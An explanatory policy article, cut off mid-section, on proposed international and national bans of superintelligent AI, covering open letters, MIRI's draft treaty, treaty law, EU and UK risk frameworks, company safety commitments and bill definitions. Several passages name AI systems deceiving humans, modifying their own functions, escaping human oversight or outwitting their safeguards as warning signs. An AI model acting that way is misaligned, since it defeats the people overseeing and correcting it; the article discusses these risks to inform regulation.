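# Banning some advanced AI systems by treaty until they can be made safe

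## The proposals and the terms needed to read them

A temporary prohibition on advanced AI is a proposed international rule under which states would forbid developers to build the most capable AI systems until safety methods are good enough. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed versions of it since 2023. The proposals all address whether states should forbid systems that nobody can yet make safe, but they differ widely on how long a ban would last. It could last six months, or until the governments behind it vote to end it. It could also last until scientists agree that the work is safe, which might take decades or never happen.

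Supporters address states because they doubt that any one company or country will stop alone. The *Summary* of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a coordination problem. Nobody gains from a superhuman machine that escapes control, but more capable AI brings real benefits, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. Some company heads have said similar things. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes two of them in its findings. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither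 offered to go first, and a treaty is one way to give each side the assurance both men asked for.

### Technical terms

Developers build a modern AI model by setting up a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, feeding data through it, and letting a program change the numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve, rather than by writing the model line by line. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that engineers grow these systems out of data and that the systems' inner workings are opaque even to their developers. Many proposals therefore target training, because if nobody can tell in advance what a run will produce, a rule that applies only to finished products may come too late.

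A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was by MIRI's account the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is ten trillion trillion operations. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days, but a building that holds them is hard to hide, which is much of the reason drafters like to write limits in FLOP. However, FLOP don't directly measure what a model can do, and as algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models over time unless somebody lowers it.

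*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a rule about "frontier AI" would cover different systems each year. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its opponents describe it in slightly different ways. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has written both "essentially all" cognitive tasks and "most" of them. The definitions in the legal drafts differ more widely.

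*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An aligned system can still do great harm if its user intends harm, so alignment is only one of several *safety methods*, which also include techniques for testing, monitoring and securing systems. When people say that a ban should last until AI is "safe", they may mean until alignment is achieved or until all of these methods are ready, and the second could make the ban years longer.

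### From a six-month pause to "not lifted before"

The first call to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium, meaning a halt intended to be temporary. The Decoder reported that the signatories included the businessmen Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the total later reached 31,810.

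The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them. Any system that followed the protocols was to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a very high standard to reach in half a year. The phrase "at least" allows a longer pause, but the signatories did not specify what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They named human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for a pause.

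The laboratories did not pause. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had been trained at GPT-4's scale by 2025, although the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to which of them were "more powerful" in the letter's sense.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The ban would also have to stay until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement replaces the time limit in the institute's 2023 letter with a lifting condition, meaning something that people must show or decide before the ban ends. It also has a different target. The 2023 letter concerned the next generation of models, which laboratories were already preparing, whereas the 2025 statement concerns superintelligence,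 which its preamble says leading companies aim to build in the coming decade. A laboratory could have trained a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 without breaching the 2025 statement.

Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both. The later list is much broader, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Signature totals vary by source and date. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the institute's list of open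 letters has shown 134,015.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who reject unregulated development may want anything from light rules to a total ban. The 64% figure is more relevant to the statement's demand.

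Russell, one of the signatories, described the demand as a requirement for adequate safety measures before a dangerous technology goes ahead, and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," as quoted by Hardin. On that reading, superintelligence would be treated roughly like a new drug awaiting a regulator's approval. The wording also allows a stricter reading, because the signatories don't say who would judge the consensus or how to measure public support.

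Since then, supporters of a ban have drafted legal texts. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement meant first for the United States and China. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London put forward bills that would ban superintelligence at home. The bills would also commit each government to seeking a ban abroad, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

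### How a treaty comes to bind a state

No treaty in force prohibits anyone from developing an AI system because of its capabilities. The stages a treaty goes through show how far the existing texts are from such a treaty. Most of the rules for these stages are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

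Suppose a conference of states negotiates a treaty banning training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The states first adopt the text, by a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the ban. Representatives then sign. Signature of a treaty this important would normally be subject to ratification, so signing would not yet express a state's consent to be bound. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory that rushed to finish a giant training run in the meantime would at least risk being accused of breaking this duty.

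Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs to comply, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A state that missed the signing can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

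A state that has ratified the treaty may not yet be bound by its main prohibition, because the treaty must also enter into force. The treaty's text normally sets the conditions for this. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require particular kinds of state to be among them. An AI treaty might, for example, require ratification by every country that hosts a frontier developer. Early joiners would then not have to stop while the leading countries continued, but any one of those leading countries could keep the treaty from taking effect. If the text sets no conditions, the treaty enters into force once all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound.

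A treaty can take years to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. By comparison, AI developers went from one model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to about 30 in roughly two years. Negotiators can reduce the delay by agreeing that signature alone will express a state's consent to be bound, or that states will apply some or all of the treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

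A state that has consented to a treaty is a party once the treaty is in force for it. A party must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). A treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent (Article 34), although a rule that begins in a treaty can eventually bind them as international custom. A treaty among a hundred states banning superintelligence would not itself prohibit any other state from building it.

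### Declarations and company promises

Governments often announce shared aims in a declaration. According to the United Nations guide, they often choose that word deliberately to show that they do not mean to create binding obligations, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, because the two governments intended it to bind them. Whether a future "declaration" on AI is binding will likewise depend on whether the states meant to take on legal duties, and a communiqué about restraint may create none. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and added that the urgency required practical solutions.

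A company's promise is even further from a treaty, because a company is not a state and usually wrote the promise itself. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists three such promises. Meta said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology advanced beyond its safeguards. The senator's office adds that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Anthropic did withhold its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks, as Miotti acknowledges while arguing for a ban, but its promise did not oblige other developers to do the same. Anthropic later released a scaled-back version to the public.

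### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about a temporary prohibition tend to combine three separate questions. The first is whether the risk is unacceptable, meaning too high to take regardless of the activity's ordinary benefits. The second is whether waiting would reduce the risk, which depends on what researchers do with the time and whether developers elsewhere also stop. A person may think the risk is unacceptable and still expect a ban to give the lead to whoever violates it. The third is what legal form the ban should take: one that expires on a set date, one that lasts until a condition is met, or a permanent one that states would have to amend.

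Bengio and Miotti both want a prohibition now, but they differ on the prospects for making superintelligence safe. Bengio, in the remarks that Hardin quotes, speaks of advancing safely towards superintelligence once scientists have worked out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. Miotti sees "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control of machines vastly more capable than themselves. He also warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could reduce the resources needed to build such machines to below what monitors can detect. If Bengio is right about the science, the treaty needs a procedure for lifting the ban that works and that rivals trust. That procedure could go unused for a very long time if Miotti is right, while the ban becomes harder to police every year.

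## What makes a risk unacceptable

Lawmakers, safety regulators and AI companies have all judged some risks unacceptable, but by different methods. European lawmakers judge particular uses of AI unacceptable. Britain's workplace safety regulator compares the chance of death with a numerical limit. AI companies promised in 2024 to judge each model against the safeguards they had for it. The method determines what would have to change before a temporary ban could end.

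### Uses that the European Union forbids

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four classes of risk. Article 5 lists the practices in the top class, "unacceptable risk". Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025), a guide from a compliance company, counts eight of them in the original law:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
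- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or disadvantaged people
- scoring people socially in ways that lead to disproportionately bad treatment
- predicting crimes purely from a person's profile
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
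- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places

Some of these bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, for example. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal commentary, therefore distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones.

Banned AI practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values", according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The objection is to what the system does to people, so better engineering would not remove it. A social-scoring program that made fewer mistakes would still be open to the same objection, so the ban on it has no natural end.

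As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5 applies when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. It does not cover training, so a company in Paris could train a superintelligence without breaching it, provided that nobody then supplied or used the system for a practice it prohibits. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the risks, but they do not forbid any level of capability.

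The Commission must review the list of banned practices in Article 5 every year and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. Changing Article 5 takes new legislation, but the Commission can amend much of the separate list of "high-risk" uses on its own authority. In its first review, from May 2026, the Commission set two conditions for reopening the list of bans. A new practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for changes so soon after the bans began to apply in February 2025. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed further bans.

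The Commission also went through 3,791 incidents that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. It set aside "hypothetical" ones and examined only damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. Starting from a record of past harms is a sensible way to find out whether employers are misusing emotion recognition, but such a review is unlikely ever to recommend banning a system that might cause human extinction, because extinction cannot appear in the record. One member state raised something closer to a dangerous capability, AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission answered that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, and marked the subject for monitoring.

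It did find a gap for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators closed the gap with an amending regulation in July 2026, and the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). Under the official text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, nobody may supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. A supplier of a general image generator breaks the law only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. An illegal generator could therefore become legal once its supplier adds a filter that works. Supporters want this kind of conditional ban for superintelligence, although this one covers a narrow harm and still does not restrict training.

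### Limits on the chance of death

Safety regulators often ask how likely an activity is to kill someone. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts these risks into three regions, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, while those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable and small enough that regulators seldom ask for more safeguards. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth.

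HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives numbers for the boundaries. The unacceptable region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk, and at 1 in 1,000 for workers. The broadly acceptable region lies below about 1 in a million for both groups. If a plant exposed its neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, its owners would ordinarily have to reduce the risk or close the plant, however much electricity it produced.

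HSE first developed this approach for nuclear power stations. When other industries adopted it, HSE cautioned that the same limits need not apply everywhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. No regulator has adopted 1 in 10,000 as a limit for advanced AI. The figure is an example of what a cautious government already demands of a technology with large benefits.

### A 10% chance of extinction

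Suppose building superintelligence would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is within the range that worried AI researchers give. HSE's limit is yearly, so the comparison depends on how many years the 10% is spread over. If the yearly chance *p* is constant and the total chance reaches 10% after *n* years, then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.1.

| Period | Yearly chance of extinction | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
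|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10%, or 1 in 10 | 1,000 times the limit |
| 10 years | about 1.05%, or 1 in 95 | about 105 times |
| 100 years | about 0.105%, or 1 in 950 | about 10.5 times |

The period would have to be more than a thousand years for the risk to fall within the limit.

The scale of a risk can be measured in expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 10% chance of extinction over a decade comes to 800 million expected deaths. That is a hundred times the expected deaths if everyone alive faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, which would come to 800,000 a year, or about 8 million over the decade.

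These averages do not show how the deaths are distributed. In nine cases out of ten nobody dies, and in the tenth everybody does, including the people who would have rebuilt. Expected deaths also leave out the generations that would never be born. HSE already treats large accidents separately from the risk to one person. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit equals only 0.01 expected deaths a year.

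Someone who favours fast development might answer that advanced AI could cure diseases that now kill tens of millions of people a year. Under HSE's framework, such benefits can justify a risk in the tolerable region but ordinarily not one above the limit, which is what "unacceptable" means. It is fair to ask whether a rule made for reactors and chemical plants should apply to a technology with such large possible benefits, and the arithmetic cannot settle that question.

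### When the probability is an opinion

A more damaging objection is that nobody has measured the 10%. An engineer estimating the risk from a chemical plant can look up how often valves fail and operators misread gauges, but there is no such record for superintelligences. Some experts say 10% when asked, and others say far less than 1%. Comparing the 10% with HSE's limit therefore compares a guess with a figure that engineers can often test against experience.

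The objection is right about the evidence, so the table above is not a measurement. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over ten years. For the risk to be under that limit, the experts who say 10% would have to be too high by a factor of a hundred. They may be, but anyone who is confident that the true figure is below 0.1% needs grounds for that confidence, and the lack of data makes those grounds just as hard to find.

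British regulators can judge a risk unacceptable even when it can't be quantified. The three regions in HSE's framework apply to all risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. The same paper accepts that society may want to control a threat people do not yet understand, and gives genetically modified organisms as an example.

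The case for banning AI systems before their risk can be measured is close to the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The declaration covers the environment, but trade law allows provisional measures on similar grounds. Extinction is irreversible, and supporters of a ban can argue that no one could measure how often AI causes it without waiting for it to happen.

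A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires anyone proposing a dangerous activity to show first that it is safe. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* takes this position by demanding scientific consensus before the ban is lifted. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration alone does not justify that requirement. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay a protective measure, but the measure must still be cost-effective.

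Critics of precaution point out that almost anything could end in disaster, including a ban, which could hand superintelligence to the one government that cheated. Precaution therefore has to be limited to risks that are at least somewhat plausible, and it has to take into account the dangers of the remedy. The danger from superintelligence is probably plausible enough, given how many leading researchers take it seriously. Whether a ban is the more cautious course is less clear, since that depends on whether waiting would reduce the risk.

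Anthropic (2026) describes a small case of precaution. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could do this alone because the safeguards were affordable, but it admits that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

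### Judging a system together with its safeguards

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each also promised to check how close its models were to those thresholds, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and continue developing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below them. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds.

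Under the words "unless adequately mitigated", whether a risk is unacceptable depends on both the model and the safeguards around it. For example, a model might be able to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. In January, its developer offers it to everyone on a public website, and a competent thief could copy it from the company's servers. By June, the developer has installed filters that reliably block the dangerous answers, restricted the remaining access to vetted laboratories, and secured the servers. The model itself is unchanged and could still explain how to make the weapon, but the risk, which was intolerable in January, may now be tolerable.

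Only the Seoul test, which judges a system together with its safeguards, makes sense of the demand that a system be "unacceptable until safety catches up". If the use itself is wrong, as with social scoring, better safeguards can't make it acceptable, and the ban ends only when legislators change their minds. A numerical limit on risk can support a temporary ban, but only if regulators apply it to a system together with its safeguards, which makes it the Seoul test with a number attached. A chemical plant, for example, can move from the unacceptable region to the tolerable one by fitting a better valve, because engineers calculate the risk of the plant with its valves. If they calculated the danger of the chemicals alone, no safeguard could change the result.

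An acceptable risk can quickly become unacceptable if someone steals the model or finds a way around its filters. A treaty that lifts a ban once safeguards are adequate therefore needs a way to reimpose it if they fail. This is hard because nobody can recall a copied model the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car.

Filters and locked servers may not be enough to make a superintelligence safe, since it could be better at getting round them than its guards are at maintaining them. Safety might then require a different design, of the kind Bengio hopes for. The new design would be permissible while the old one remained unacceptable, but a treaty that simply banned "superintelligence" would have to treat both alike.

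### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and many did. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes policies from at least ten of the original 16 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that the policies still included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short.

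At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds were meant to identify when a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. If the nations had agreed on them, companies would have had an outside standard to meet. Under the companies' own commitments, each company set its own threshold, with advice from its government if it wanted, and judged for itself whether it had crossed it.

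Anthropic had made the strongest commitment to pause, but it dropped that 2023 promise in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

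Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it keeps some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

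Anthropic's old policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. Under the July version, the company instead explains in new "risk reports" whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risk of training or releasing a model. A finding of unacceptable risk is supposed to rule out weighing risks against benefits in this way.

Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The company's defenders can reply that it explained the change openly and still publishes more than the law requires. The Seoul text permits such changes, since its signatories noted that their approaches to all eight detailed commitments "may evolve", provided that they announced the changes and gave reasons.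 One of the eight includes the promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control, so a company can revise even that promise by publishing an explanation.

Some governments have since turned parts of the voluntary system into law. Anthropic lists California, New York and the EU among those that have begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. This requirement is much weaker than a duty to stop, but it makes it harder for a company to have no plan.

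Both sides of the treaty debate can cite Anthropic's retreat. Supporters can say it confirms their view that no company will stop alone, and Anthropic itself now writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Sceptics can cite Anthropic's other stated reason, that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A treaty would not solve this problem. If a model's developers, who have full access to it, cannot tell whether it is too dangerous, inspectors from rival states will probably disagree about it too.

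### The Council of Europe's duty to consider a ban

One existing treaty text mentions a moratorium on AI. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

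Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments only to assess whether a ban is needed, so a government that considered one and decided against it would have complied. Each government also decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because the article covers uses, like Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, it does not clearly oblige anyone to consider halting the training of a dangerous model. It is useful to supporters of a treaty on superintelligence mostly as a precedent, since governments as different as Japan, Ukraine and the United States signed a text that treats a moratorium on AI as a legitimate option.

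The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention will enter into force three months or more after it has five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. Any ban in the EU that followed from Article 16(4) of the convention would therefore probably be added to Article 5 of the Act.

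### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, supporters of stricter limits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" against "universally unacceptable risks". By the campaign's count, it has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. More than 90 organisations also back it.

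A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. The dangers campaigners list, which include engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, would need different kinds of red line. States could ban the use of AI to manipulate children, much as the EU has done. To prevent AI from helping people engineer pandemics, they would more likely have to judge what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It is hard to see what a red line against mass unemployment would forbid, because unemployment results from millions of separate decisions to use lawful products.

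The campaigners wanted the agreement reached and operational by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They also wanted it to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds. Five months after the campaign's launch, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had concluded no such agreement. States can discuss red lines, among other matters, in the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and a state can take part without accepting any limit on what its developers build.

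## Which AI systems a prohibition would cover

Before starting a large training run, a company would need to know whether a ban on superintelligence covers the model it hopes to produce. Drafters have written three main legal definitions. MIRI wrote one for its draft treaty, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote another for a bill in the US Congress, and the campaign group ControlAI wrote the third for a British bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September 2026. All three depend at least partly on the harm a system could do, which is hard to establish before it is built. The drafters therefore also restrict the resources, skills and research that lead towards such a system.

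### The wording of the definitions

MIRI's researchers have written two versions of their treaty, one of which, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI that could only advise a human attacker would not count, because it could not execute the plan. An AI that could take power from every government but could not kill everyone might not count either.

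*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence in its introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that beat people at everything except judging poetry would not fit that description, but it might still be able to destroy humanity.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Disempowering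 humanity is a lower threshold than destroying it, and undermining one government is an even lower one.

The lawmakers had narrowed the human-performance definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it now covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability and doesn't mention one that only matches it. Neither report mentions systems that could easily be modified, though the journalists may have left that part out when they paraphrased the definition.

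The British definition concerns national security and makes no comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in its May 2026 draft, covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police) in their work. In PoliticsHome, Sobel explained the emphasis on security by calling a superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could own.

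Out-Law quotes the definition in the bill as introduced in September, which differs from the May draft only in replacing "capabilities" with "capability". British statutes ordinarily treat singular and plural alike, so the change should make no difference. The bill still restricts precursors, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the government to back the bill, but that the government says it is not the right approach.

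### The definitions applied to four systems

The table applies each definition alone, without the rules on precursors.

| System | MIRI's treaty | Sanders–Casar summary | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current frontier model | No | Arguably | Possibly, if it is good enough at hacking |
| A narrow system that outperforms people at biology | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A human-level system that automates AI research | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
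| A weak model that is easy to make much stronger | Not until someone does it | Yes, if the result would match people | Not until someone does it |

MIRI's definition leaves out today's frontier models, and Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing AI. Whether the Sanders–Casar summary covers today's models depends on whose performance a model has to match and how broad a "broad range" is. A current model probably matches an average adult across many subjects, but matching the best specialist in each is much harder. In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, software developer Ganglani (2026) argues that no model on the market meets the bill's definition, since even the best fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But a model could fail at those tasks and still beat people at most others, so these failures don't settle whether it meets the definition.

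The UK definition might cover a current model that is very good at hacking. It does not require the system to act on its own, so a prosecutor could argue that a model able to break into government networks can "circumvent" the intelligence services, even if a person directs it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, has a narrower definition, under which a superintelligence must be able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

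A model might design viruses better than any biologist but have no other unusual ability. Ganglani thinks such a model would arguably meet the catastrophe part of the American definition. The wording of the summary makes this doubtful, because someone else would still have to plan an attack, make the virus and release it. A pandemic could overwhelm the British police, but it is hard to argue that the model itself has the capability to neutralise them. None of the three definitions clearly covers this model, even though it could help kill millions of people.

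An AI that only matches human AI researchers met the definition of 3 September, but it may not meet the 23 September definition unless a court counts its speed or the number of copies that could work at once. This gap is serious for supporters of a ban. Scher and colleagues warn that AIs doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they want development to stop before such AIs exist.

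Only the Sanders–Casar summary deals directly with the weak model, but it does not define "easily". A laboratory with ten thousand chips can easily make changes that are impossible for a hobbyist, so on a broad reading the summary would cover any downloadable model that a rich company could greatly improve.

### Why the drafts restrict precursors

Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so a ban that covered only finished superintelligences would give inspectors little to check. A developer could also claim that it had not meant to build one.

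Under MIRI's treaty, if a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the parties will presume that it was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to prove only the size of the training run, not the developer's intent. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

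According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the American bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This would cover the virus-designing model that the main definition probably misses. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would lead to closer supervision rather than make the system illegal.

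### The UK bill's resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's May draft has the most detailed treatment of precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

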